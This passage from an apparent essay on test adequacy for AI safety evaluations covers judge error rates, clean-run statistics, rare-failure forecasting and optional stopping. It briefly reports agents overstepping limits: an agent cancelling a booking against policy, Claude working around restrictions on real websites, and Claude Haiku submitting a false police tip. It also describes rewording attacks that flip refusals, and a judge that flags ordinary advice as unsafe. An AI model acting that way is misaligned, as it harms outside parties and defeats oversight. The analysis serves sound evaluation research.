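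Their overall agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers found that most disagreements came from different readings of the principles, and few from carelessness. In one case, o3 flagged an answer for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice, although the answer had an educational purpose. If s leaves unclear whether that is a violation, no set of tests can determine whether the model complies.

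One response is to replace the document with a list of narrower claims and test those. LEST, the method in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, takes this approach. Applied to the system cards for Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it produced 56 safety claims, of which prompts can test 29 and a benchmark exercises 17. Of the 27 that prompts can't test, 18 concern internal behaviour or evaluations that outsiders can't reproduce, 6 concern a single component such as a filter, and 3 are statements that no response could confirm or contradict. Prompts can test 20 of the 31 claims about Claude but only 9 of the 25 about GPT-5.5.

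A testable claim also needs a rule for what counts as passing. One claim is that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", and a model that complies with such an attempt hardly contradicts it. The researchers decided that compliance would count against 11 of the 29 testable claims, and the benchmark covered 9 of these. They had trouble agreeing on which claims compliance would count against (kappa = 0.46).

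Both models refused more than 95% of the 97 benchmark prompts. Software then turned these into 1,836 new prompts by swapping in synonyms, paraphrasing, changing which group a request was about, and making other similar changes. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, refused to list slurs against Black people but listed slurs against Asian Americans, and did so in all five runs.

Automated classifiers flagged 312 switches from refusal to compliance, and human reviewers later confirmed 19 of them. In 159 of the 312 cases, the rewriting had removed the harmful intent, leaving nothing to refuse. In the 135 cases where the intent had survived or might have, the reviewers judged that 94 responses did not comply. The 19 real failures still contradicted 6 of the 9 claims. Requirement coverage was a weak criterion here because all nine claims had counted as covered before the rewriting began. LEST counts a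 claim as covered once a single prompt applies to it.

### Coverage of a prompt

*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) defines another criterion on natural language. It applies to tests of code written by a language model rather than to safety evaluations, but it addresses the same problem of turning sentences into a list of things to test.

In their example, a developer asks a model for a function that averages the whole numbers from n to m, rounds the result and converts it to binary, and returns −1 if n is greater than m. Suppose the model's code omits the −1 case. Two ordinary tests, such as 1 to 5 and 7 to 13, run every line and pass. Statement coverage is complete, because a missing feature has no lines to cover. Prompt coverage uses the sentences of the request as its list of what to test, so it shows that no test covers the −1 case.

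To decide whether a test T covers a requirement Rᵢ, Tambon and colleagues use a language model's surprise, H, which is high when the model finds a text improbable. The test covers the requirement if

H(T | R, with extra attention on Rᵢ) − H(T | R) < τ,

where R is the full set of requirements and τ is a threshold of zero or below. In other words, the test must become less surprising when the researchers steer the model's attention towards that sentence. On two collections of programming problems, tests written to increase prompt coverage found 49% and 57% of the faults, while tests written to increase code coverage found 18% and 24%.

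The sentences of a behaviour document could serve as a list of requirements in the same way. But "be honest" needs many tests, whereas one may be enough for "return −1 if n is greater than m". The method also relies on a model to decide which requirements a test covers, and that model can be wrong.

### Oracles, and a program that reverses the ranking of two criteria

Testers can measure coverage without an oracle, but they can't find failures without one. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, complained that theories of testing had mostly taken the oracle for granted. They named three properties that an oracle can have:

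- A complete oracle passes the program whenever it behaves correctly on the test, so it never raises a false alarm.
- A sound oracle passes the program only when it behaves correctly on the test, so it never misses a failure.
- A perfect oracle is both complete and sound.

Suppose an oracle for the ticket program only checks that the price is $0 or $10. It is complete, because every correct price passes. It isn't sound, because it also passes a wrong price of $0 for the six-year-old. Staats and colleagues think real oracles are rarely sound, since they usually check only part of what a program does. A release decision based on passed tests can therefore miss faults.

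The paper's main example is a program that repeats two instructions forever. It outputs the number in its temporary storage, which starts at 0. Then it reads an input, doubles it and stores the result. The specification requires each output to equal the previous input, or 0 in the first round, so the doubling is a fault. The inputs are the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50.

One adequacy criterion requires all 100 possible single-round tests. Another requires just one two-round test, with inputs chosen at random. The table shows the probability of detecting the fault under each criterion.

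| Criterion | Oracle checks the output only | Oracle checks the output and the storage |
|---|---|---|
| All one-round tests | 0 | 1 |
| One two-round test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

After one round the output is always 0, as it should be, and the doubled number is still in storage. An oracle that checks only outputs can't detect the fault with one-round tests, however many are run. With a two-round test it misses the fault only if the first input is 0, which happens one time in 100. If the oracle also checks the storage, the one-round tests always expose the fault, and the two-round test misses it only if both inputs are 0, which happens one time in 10,000. So the two-round criterion is better when the oracle checks only outputs, and the one-round criterion is better when it also checks the storage.

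The program matters too. Staats and colleagues point out that the fault could be in the other instruction, so that the program stores the input correctly and doubles it on the way out. Its outputs would be the same as before, but the stored value would always be correct. Checking it would therefore add nothing, and the probabilities would be 0 and 0.99 with either oracle.

"Programs, Tests, and Oracles: The Foundations of Testing Revisited" concludes that researchers should compare criteria only with the oracle held fixed. It also defines a "complete adequacy criterion", which applies to a test set and an oracle as a pair.

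### What a judge can't read

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 simulated conversations in which AI agents handled requests from airline and retail customers. In one, a customer asks to cancel a reservation that the airline's policy does not allow anyone to cancel. The agent cancels it anyway, the conversation ends politely, and a model judge that reads the transcript passes the conversation.

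Human annotators confirmed 11 cases in which an agent changed the database when it should not have. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, depending on the version, and a stronger judge passed 6. A simple program flagged all 11 by comparing whether each task called for a database change with whether one had happened, though it could not have detected an agent cancelling the wrong booking. The program had an advantage because it was given in advance which tasks called for a change, but it also used a record of the agent's actions. Like the storage in the two-line program, this record exposed faults that the conversation didn't.

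When Im gave the stronger judge the company's policy, it caught all 11 forbidden changes but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures. It gained soundness on those cases but lost completeness. The original judge repeated its own verdict 98.2% of the time but agreed with the benchmark's official scoring only 56.2% of the time, so getting the same verdict when rerunning a judge does not show that the verdict is correct.

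Probes that read a model's activations seem equivalent to checking the storage. A reliable probe for a harmful intention might detect it on one short prompt, while a judge of outputs would need a long task in which the model acted on it. Testers might therefore reasonably choose different tests if they had a good probe. But the two-line program's specification implies exactly which number should be in storage, whereas no behaviour document specifies what a model's activations should be. Someone therefore has to interpret the probe's readings, and the probe can miss things and raise false alarms like any other oracle.

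### How often model judges are wrong

The effect of a judge's errors depends on how common failures are. Let α be the true failure rate, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable responses that it wrongly flags. As Stanford AIMS Lab explains, the expected measured rate is

TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α).

The judge in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) did well against human labels on 320 responses, with a true positive rate of 85.1% and a false positive rate of 1.1%. A judge with these rates will report about 18% failures when the true rate is 20%, but about 1.2% when the true rate is 0.1%, and in the latter case more than nine in ten of its flags will be false. This helps explain why so few of LEST's 312 flags survived, and why human review of flagged responses is so valuable when failures are rare.

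Reviewing the responses that a judge flags does not catch the failures it passes. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested Jev, a commercial safety judge that reports a probability with each verdict. Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 responses that humans had labelled harmful (11.2%) and raised no confident false alarms. Two open classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, confidently passed 10.9% and 12.4%.

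A second judge helps less than it would if the judges' errors were independent. In that case, Llama-Guard-3 would have shared about 3 of Jev's 30 misses, but it shared 15. In a separate set of 10 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed, no other model judge, including frontier models, caught more than one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) likewise found that judges can agree almost unanimously and still be wrong. Its judges did little better than chance on responses to adversarial attacks, but the sample was hard because it contained only responses that another judge had already flagged.

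A developer can't safely borrow a judge's error rate from another study. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% for its judge, but this is 26 misses out of all 270 responses checked, including the safe ones. The paper's other figures imply about 195 real violations, so the judge missed roughly 13% of them. A judge's errors can also be mostly false alarms. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, the judge raised 112 false alarms on responses from agents with stored memories and missed only 2 failures. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) compared safety judges on 35,508 responses and found none that was best on every measure.

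Subject matter makes a large difference to how model judges perform. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), agreement between two model judges, measured by kappa, was above 0.88 for abusive or dangerous content, but 0.69 for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics and 0.61 for sycophancy. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) found that six judges were more reliable on violence than on advice in regulated fields such as finance. One of the six marked most of the advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give it.

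Another judge, Command-A, gave the advice the same safety verdict across six languages 98.7% of the time. Its chance-corrected agreement with itself was only 0.09, because it called nearly everything safe. The high percentage is therefore very little evidence of whether it would recognise an unsafe answer in Hindi.

Judges seem to do better on narrow questions. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) used three judges, each for a specific behaviour, such as editing files when the user had only asked a question. Two of them matched a human annotator in every case the human could decide. The third disagreed over edits the human considered too minor to count, although the instructions were to count any edit. This is weak evidence, with only ten cases per judge, but it suggests that some apparent judge errors are due to vague specifications.

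### An amended definition

The effort that testers put into drawing out a behaviour also matters. A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab describes work by Chouldechova and colleagues, who sent plain harmful requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B Chat, with no special attack technique. They sampled 50 responses to each request at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of requests. The chapter also compares 50 testers who spend an hour each on a wide range of attacks with 5 experts who spend ten hours each on a single kind. Both teams put in 50 hours, but the larger team is more likely to find a neglected category, while the experts are more likely to find a difficult attack.

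A skilled tester chooses each prompt in light of the model's previous answers, which a list of prompts doesn't capture. The prompts that failed against one model may therefore be quite different from those the same tester would have tried on another.

For AI models, then, a stopping rule should have the form

C(p, s, t, o, e) → {true, false},

where p is the system as configured, s is a stated claim about it, t is a set of inputs with the number of runs for each, o is the oracle, and e is the effort spent drawing the behaviour out. The first four correspond to the complete adequacy criterion of Staats and colleagues, with repetitions added. Adequacy belongs to the whole combination. The same prompts could be adequate for the claim that a model usually refuses to list slurs when asked directly, and inadequate for the claim that nobody can make it do so.

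The LEST study fills the slots like this:

| Slot | LEST |
|---|---|
| System (p) | Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, with no system prompt and mostly default settings |
| Claim (s) | Each of the nine covered claims that compliance could contradict |
| Tests (t) | 97 benchmark prompts and 1,836 rewrites, with one run each and four more for rewrites that apparently turned a refusal into compliance |
| Oracle (o) | A majority vote of three classifiers, then human review of the switches they flagged |
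| Effort (e) | Seven kinds of automatic rewriting, which did not adapt to the models' answers |

Testing did not refute three of the nine claims, and the researchers were right to report these as "no counterexample observed" rather than as verified. Nobody reviewed the responses that the classifiers passed, and one of the three classifiers was WildGuard, which missed about one in eight harmful responses with high confidence in tests by Lee and colleagues. Most prompts ran only once. A person who read each refusal and tried again might have gotten the model to comply.

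## Whether a finite set of tests can ever be enough

The LEST researchers could say only that they had seen no counterexample to three of the safety claims they tested. In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart proved that properly structured tests can demonstrate that a program contains no errors. But the proof helps only if someone can show that the tests have the right structure, which turned out to be difficult.

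### The ideal criterion

Goodenough and Gerhart wanted a criterion to have two properties. Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes them in logical notation, which comes to this:

- A criterion is reliable for a program if the program passes either all of the adequate test sets or none of them.
- A criterion is valid for a program if, whenever the program gives a wrong output for some input, it fails at least one adequate test set.

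If a criterion is both reliable and valid, passing one adequate test set proves the program correct. Suppose an incorrect program passes an adequate test set. Because the criterion is valid, the program must fail some other adequate test set, and because the criterion is reliable, it must then fail the first one too. This contradicts the assumption that it passed.

For the faulty ticket program, branch coverage is valid but not reliable, because the ages 3 and 30 satisfy it without exposing the fault, while 6 and 30 expose it. A rule that accepts only the ages 30 and 40 is reliable, since there is just one adequate test set, but it isn't valid, because the program passes that set. The difficulty is getting both properties, since Zhu and colleagues report that every criterion has at least one of them for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the faulty program passes every adequate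 test set, which makes the criterion reliable.

Testing every input would be enough, but many programs accept infinitely many inputs. Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, proved that no computable procedure can choose, for every program, a finite set of tests that is sure to expose any error. This follows from the halting problem. For any calculation, we can write a program that accepts a number n, runs the calculation for n steps, and outputs 1 if it has finished and 0 if it hasn't. If the specification requires the output to always be 0, the program is correct exactly when the calculation never finishes. Running the tests chosen by such a procedure would therefore reveal whether the calculation ever finishes, which no general procedure can determine.

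One way to make a finite set of tests sufficient is to assume something about the program in advance. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow considered only control structures that a finite-state machine can represent.

Language models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, so they have finitely many inputs, but this does little to exempt them from Howden's result. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^50 prompts that are ten fragments long. Even testing every prompt couldn't rule out a failure, because a prompt that sometimes produces a harmful response can produce only harmless ones in any finite number of runs. Unless the sampling settings exclude unlikely words, every possible response also has some probability, however small, so we know without testing that a model can produce a harmful one.

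### The arithmetic of a clean run

A claim about a failure rate is more modest. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of independent trials. The chance that n trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n, and the 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, they bound the failure rate at about 1%, and 3,000 bound it at about 0.1%. A bound of one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. Rates that low matter for widely used models. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate produces about one harmful output a day if it answers a million queries a day.

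A run of 10,000 trials without a failure barely distinguishes a tiny failure rate from none. A model that never fails is certain to produce a clean run, but a model that fails once in a million trials will also produce one 99% of the time. A clean run is therefore only about 1.01 times as likely if the model never fails. Someone who had considered the two possibilities equally likely should raise their probability that the model never fails from 50% to 50.25%.

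### The evidential ceiling

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses this arithmetic to derive a limit on what a benchmark can establish. Kaur defines the evidential ceiling of a test as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between two hypotheses, given a fixed testing budget. The failure rate is p under the unsafe hypothesis and rp under the safe one, where r is below 1. Kaur mostly sets r to 0.5 because safety reports commonly claim to have halved a failure rate.

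Each clean trial multiplies the odds of the unsafe hypothesis by (1 − p)/(1 − rp), so n clean trials multiply them by

Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n ≈ e^(−np(1 − r)).

Reducing Λ to a threshold τ or below requires about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)) clean trials. If the budget allows at most N trials, no clean result can reach the threshold when p is below about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)). For example, with 100,000 trials and r = 0.5, even halving the odds (τ = 0.5) is impossible for failure rates below about 1 in 72,000.

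Kaur sets the threshold at τ = 1/(L · O), where O is the prior odds that the model is unsafe and L is how many times worse it is to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If L is 100 and the prior odds are even, τ is 0.01, which corresponds to the last row of this table of Kaur's results for r = 0.5.

| Clean trials needed to | p = 1 in 100 | p = 1 in 1,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 100,000 |
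|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the odds that the model is unsafe | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Cut the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cut the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

If the safe hypothesis is that the model never fails, r is 0 and these numbers roughly halve. When p is one in a million, cutting the odds a hundredfold still takes about 4.6 million trials without a failure.

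Kaur examined what failure rates eight published test suites, with between 250 and 2,100 prompts each, can detect. A model that fails 1% of the time has less than a 5% chance of getting through 299 prompts without a failure, and seven of the eight suites are at least that long. A model that fails 0.1% of the time would get through the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench without a failure 59% of the time, and through the longest suite 12% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that fails 1% of the time and one that fails 0.5% of the time, a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model, more than any of the suites contains.

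The audit is crude because it takes only the number of prompts from each suite and assumes the failure rates. Kaur acknowledges that two of the suites don't measure harmful outputs, since XSTest measures how often a model refuses safe requests and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. So the audit shows how much the suites could establish at best.

Kaur also argues that a benchmark run with no failures can be stronger evidence than a single failure. With 520 prompts and a p of 1%, the run with no failures provides about 1.4 times as many bits of evidence. This is correct but easy to misread, because both results are evidence that the model is safe. The unsafe hypothesis predicts about five failures here and the safe one predicts two or three, so even a single failure favors the safe hypothesis.

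Better attacks can achieve more than longer lists of prompts. Suppose a red-teaming campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the tested model is unsafe fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this when p is 0.1%. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85% of acceptable models, its failure cuts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to get. A tester would have to run the same campaign against a model already known to be unsafe and estimate how often it succeeds against acceptable ones. A hundred prompts from an expert who adapts each one to the last answer count as a single trial.

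### Estimating rates too small to observe

Researchers can estimate some rare failure rates without waiting for failures to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from each query's elicitation probability, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be one in a million even if every response seen so far was a refusal. In most of the paper's experiments, the researchers computed the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model, which takes much less compute than sampling.

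Jones and colleagues then forecast the highest elicitation probability among a larger number of queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. The method assumes that −ln Q(n) falls as a power of n, which follows if the extreme values have a Gumbel tail. For example, suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third for ten times as many queries. Reducing it by another third gives a forecast of about 1 in 460 for 10,000 queries, and doing so again gives about 1 in 60 for 100,000. In practice, they fit a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

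They tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their experiments on the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. These forecasts are good for such a long extrapolation, but they depend on the test queries coming from the same source as the later ones. The simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers, and the researchers checked forecasts over at most a thousandfold increase in queries.

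Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate the chance of a harmful response to a single query. They alter the model's activations to make an unsafe version that complies more often, sample from that version, and correct for the difference. Suppose the original model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving a particular harmful answer, so that 500 ordinary samples would probably not include it. If the unsafe version has a 1 in 2 chance, about 250 of its 500 samples will contain the answer. Each of those counts as 0.0002, the ratio of the two probabilities, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, which matches the original model's probability.

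The method needs access to the model's weights, and the unsafe version has to produce the same kinds of harmful response as the original. The judge's errors also affect the results. With a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, false alarms could far outnumber real failures even if the judge rarely makes them.

The researchers also used their estimates to predict the worst risk among unseen queries, and the predictions were accurate. However, they had written 25 versions of each of 309 harmful requests and split the versions at random, so most of the "unseen" queries were presumably rewordings of requests they had already tested. The result is therefore weaker evidence that the predictions would be accurate for new kinds of request.

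### Test hypotheses

All these methods depend on assumptions that the test results don't establish. Bernot's *Testing Against Formal Specifications* makes these assumptions part of the definition of a test. A "testing context" consists of a set of hypotheses H about the program, a test set T and an oracle O. The aim is to choose them so that, if H is true, the program passes T according to O exactly when it is correct.

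Bernot's uniformity hypothesis is that if a program is right for one input in a group, it is right for every input in that group. The ticket program's specification suggests two groups, children under six and everyone else. If the hypothesis holds for both groups, testing ages 3 and 30 is enough to prove the program correct. The program passes both tests but is wrong for six-year-olds, so the hypothesis is false for this program.

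A regularity hypothesis is the assumption that a program that is correct for every input up to a certain size is also correct for larger ones. In Bernot's example, a tester checks a routine that inserts a number into a sorted list, but tries only short lists. Neither kind of hypothesis is likely to be exactly true, but Bernot argues that testers rely on such assumptions anyway and that it is better to write them down.

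Stronger hypotheses allow smaller test sets. In what Bernot calls the "lazy" example, the tester assumes the program is correct and therefore needs no tests. At the other extreme, a tester who assumes very little has to try every case, which is usually impossible.

The oracle can also depend on hypotheses. Bernot describes a program that manages a stack, a pile of numbers in which users can add or remove only the top one. The program reports the wrong top number when a user has added exactly one number since the last removal. A user can build the same pile by adding a 1, or by adding a 1 and a 2 and then removing the 2. An oracle that compares the piles' heights and their numbers from top to bottom finds no difference. But if the user then adds a 0 to each, the program correctly reports 0 at the top of the first pile and wrongly reports 2 at the top of the second. The oracle was adequate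 only under the hypothesis that the program had no hidden memory of how each pile was made.

### The assumptions behind safety tests

Safety benchmarks typically group prompts into categories such as fraud or hate speech, and a developer who reports that a category is safe is assuming something like a uniformity hypothesis. Angell and colleagues found strong evidence against it by rewording prompts. When they asked Phi-4, a small open model from Microsoft, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, they estimated the chance of a harmful response at about one in a million. When they asked how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate was 19%. This was the worst of 25 rewrites, so it isn't typical, but an attacker could easily try that many. One prompt can't represent a whole category if rewording it can change the chance of a harmful response by a factor of about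 200,000.

A developer can replace uniformity with a weaker assumption, that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive. Kaur checked this by comparing AdvBench and HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries. On average, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so the benchmarks might still resemble real attacks. But a model that never fails on prompts from one source could have any failure rate on prompts from another. For example, it could fail only on requests in a language that half the users speak but the benchmark doesn't include.

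The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the rest. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. If the 520 prompts in AdvBench came in groups of 25 with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 153 independent prompts. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures would rise from about 0.6% to about 2%.

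Running each prompt several times raises a similar problem. Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2 to each of 328 prompts. The model card, which Kaur cites, reports that 4 of the prompts produced a response judged worse than a standard refusal. Readers can calculate the share of prompts with a bad response, but not the share of the 1,640 responses that were bad, which is closer to what users experience.

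Testers make a kind of regularity hypothesis when they assume that a few responses to a prompt, or a few turns of conversation, indicate what would happen in many. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B. When they took one response to each, always using the most likely next word, 1.6% of the responses were harmful. When they sampled 10,000 responses to each, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response. More sampling can also change how models rank. Llama initially gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, a model of similar size, but to more requests than Qwen after 1,000 samples per request.

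Any inference from tests to real use assumes that the model behaves the same way in both, and that assumption fails if the model can recognise a test.

### Tests that are too dangerous to run

Weyuker's applicability axiom requires that an adequate test set exist, but not that it be safe to run. Safety isn't a concern when testing ticket software, because a wrong price in a test harms nobody. But when testers give an AI agent access to the internet, a failure during the test can cause the harm they wanted to prevent.

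Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

This problem is worse for rare failures because testing for them takes more trials. Suppose a developer plans three million trials on the live internet to show that an agent attacks outsiders less than once in a million tasks. If the true rate is one in 100,000, the full plan would produce about 30 real attacks. The developer could stop after the first, but only if somebody noticed it. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes a July incident in which Claude Haiku 4.5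 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Developers can instead run such tests in a simulation, assuming the agent would do the same on the real internet, or they can exclude the dangerous tests from what adequacy requires. But an agent barred from the live internet during testing may well get access to it after release. The developer should therefore report the exclusion and the assumption made in place of the missing tests, as with safety claims that no prompt can test.

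### Where applicability holds

Applicability should stay as a requirement for claims about a rate. If the system, the source of prompts, an accurate oracle, a confidence level and a target rate above zero are fixed, some finite number of independent trials is enough to test the claim. That number may exceed any realistic budget, but a developer can calculate it before starting. Non-exhaustive applicability also holds, because even three million random prompts leave out nearly all the possible ones.

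Applicability, the requirement that a finite adequate test set always exist, should be dropped when the claim is that a model never does something. No finite number of trials can rule out every failure rate above zero, so anyone who certifies such a claim from tests alone is relying on a further assumption. Once that assumption is stated, a finite test set can be adequate relative to it.

This creates a loophole, since under Bernot's lazy hypothesis the empty test set is adequate, which violates another of Weyuker's axioms. The obvious repair is to require that the assumptions don't imply the safety claim on their own. Even then, a developer could assume that a model which refuses one harmful prompt will refuse every other one, and run a single test. No formal property will exclude every assumption of this kind, so the assumptions need evidence of their own. Sometimes this evidence is easy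 to get. For example, a developer who assumes that a category is uniform can reword the prompts and see whether the failure rate changes. Where a failure rate may be too low for any practical benchmark to detect, Kaur recommends that developers say so and state what other evidence they are relying on.

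## Whether adding tests can make an evaluation less adequate

Weyuker's monotonicity axiom requires that an adequate test set stay adequate when tests are added. A natural rule for safety evaluations violates this axiom. The rule requires that the tests cover every category on a list and that the model pass every test, so adding a test that the model fails makes an adequate set inadequate.

Suppose 400 prompts cover every category and the model passes them all, so the evaluation counts as adequate. If someone then runs one more prompt and the model fails it, the evaluation is no longer adequate, even though the 401 prompts cover everything the 400 did. A developer could therefore go from having tested enough to not having tested enough by testing more carefully. This could easily happen. A model that fails on one random prompt in 1,000 has a 67% chance of passing 400 prompts, and then a 33%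 chance of failing at least one of the next 400.

### Weyuker's theorem

The second half of the rule is the correctness condition, which fits badly with monotonicity. Weyuker proved that if a criterion is monotonic and includes the correctness condition, then any program with an adequate test set is correct.

Let t be an adequate test set for the program p, and let x be any input. The set t ∪ {x} contains every test in t, so by monotonicity it is adequate too. By the correctness condition, p passes every test in an adequate set, so p passes x. Since x was arbitrary, p is correct on every input.

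The proof holds for any test set t, so a program with even one fault has no adequate test set, and the criterion violates applicability. A tester would have to know that the program was correct before knowing that a test set was adequate. The ticket program, for example, wrongly lets six-year-olds in free. If the ages 3 and 30 were adequate, then 3, 6 and 30 would be adequate by monotonicity. But the program fails on 6, so 3, 6 and 30 are not adequate, and therefore 3 and 30 are not either.

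The result is worse for language models, because a tester can add new runs of old prompts as well as new prompts. Only a model that could not fail on any run would have an adequate test set. OpenAI's 54,218 coding tasks, on which its monitor flagged 34 results, would be inadequate, and so would any larger set containing them.

### Two ways out

Weyuker solved this by dropping the correctness condition. The 401 prompts are then adequate even though the model failed one of them, and a developer needs to know both facts to decide on a release.

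Parrish and Zweben kept the condition and applied monotonicity only to test sets that the program passes. The proof then fails, because it requires t ∪ {x} to be adequate before anyone knows whether the program passes x. The coverage-and-passing rule satisfies this weaker axiom, because adding a test can make an adequate set inadequate only if the program fails that test.

Their version makes sense when testers repair every fault they find. A failed test leads to a new program and a new round of testing, so only the final, passing test set matters. But Zhu and colleagues separate two levels of testing. At the lower level, testers run more and more tests on one program and can use an adequacy criterion to decide when to stop. At the higher level, they repeatedly test and repair the software until it is reliable enough, which they can't judge by adequacy alone.

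Weyuker's solution suits release decisions better than Parrish and Zweben's. Under theirs, "inadequate" could mean that nobody tested a category, which calls for more tests, or that the model failed a test, which calls for fixing the model. Their solution also makes adequacy depend on the judge's mistakes. If the single failure among 401 prompts turns out to be a false alarm, the test set goes from inadequate to adequate without anyone running another test. Finally, many claims about AI models allow for some failures, and one failure in 401 prompts is compatible with a failure rate below 1%.

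Neither solution stops a developer from deleting the 401st prompt and reporting the other 400. Preventing this requires a separate rule that developers report every test they run.

### Averages and easy items

A softer rule might require the model to pass at least 95% of the prompts. Suppose it passes 80 of 100 difficult ones. If the developer adds 300 prompts that practically every model passes, and this model passes them all, its score rises to 380 out of 400, which meets the 95% threshold even though the model hasn't changed. Adding harder prompts would have lowered the score.

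According to Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, existing safety benchmarks all score models with a simple average. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, point out that averaging over several benchmarks gives extra weight to anything that more than one of them measures. For example, a model that refuses every request scores 100% on a benchmark of harmful requests and 0% on a benchmark of harmless ones, for an average of 50%. Adding a second benchmark of harmful requests raises its average to 67%, which makes a useless model look better.

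These averages measure how well the model did, so they aren't really measures of adequacy. But an average of test quality has the same problem. In item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, the information that an item provides about a test-taker is

I = a²P(1 − P),

where P is the chance of passing and a is how sharply the item separates strong test-takers from weak ones. An item with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information if the model has an even chance of passing, but only about 0.04 if it has a 99% chance. Twenty-five of the first kind provide 25 units in total, an average of 1. Adding 75 of the second kind raises the total to 28 and lowers the average to 0.28.

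Adding a test never lowers the total information, because no test provides less than zero. It can lower the average information, because an earlier test's contribution to the average shrinks as more tests are added. The neural coverage score NLC failed monotonicity for the same reason, since an earlier test's contribution does not always stay in the score.

### Looking at the results until they are good enough

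Suppose a developer wants to show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than 1% of the time. Running 299 random prompts with no failures would be enough, as would 473 with at most one failure or 628 with at most two. If the developer picks one of these plans in advance, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time has at most a 5% chance of passing.

Now suppose the developer tries 299 prompts, continues to 473 if there is a failure, and continues to 628 if the model doesn't pass at 473 either. The chance of wrongly passing the model rises to 7.6% with the second look and 9.3% with the third, so the procedure becomes less reliable as the developer adds tests.

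Statisticians call this optional stopping. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated its effect on trials comparing two treatments. The table shows the chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 5% level when the treatments are equally good.

| Number of looks at the data | Chance of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
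| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If researchers can check their results an unlimited number of times as they collect data, and stop once the results are significant, they are certain to get a false positive eventually. *Big little lies*, a review of ways to produce misleading significant results, cites a survey in which 15.6% of researchers admitted to this practice.

Under optional stopping, adequacy depends on more than which tests ran. Two developers can run the same 473 prompts and get the same single failure, though one planned all 473 from the start and the other would have stopped at 299 if none of those had failed. Their evaluation procedures have different error rates, but a criterion based only on the test set would rate them the same.

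Bayesians can reasonably object that the two developers have the same evidence about the model. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, appeals to the principle that a Bayesian conclusion depends on the prior and the data, not on why testing stopped. But I think both sides are answering sensible questions.

The Bayesian asks what to believe about one model, while a regulator who lets every developer use the three-look procedure will approve 9.3% of the models whose failure rate is exactly 1%.

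### Stopping rules that control the error

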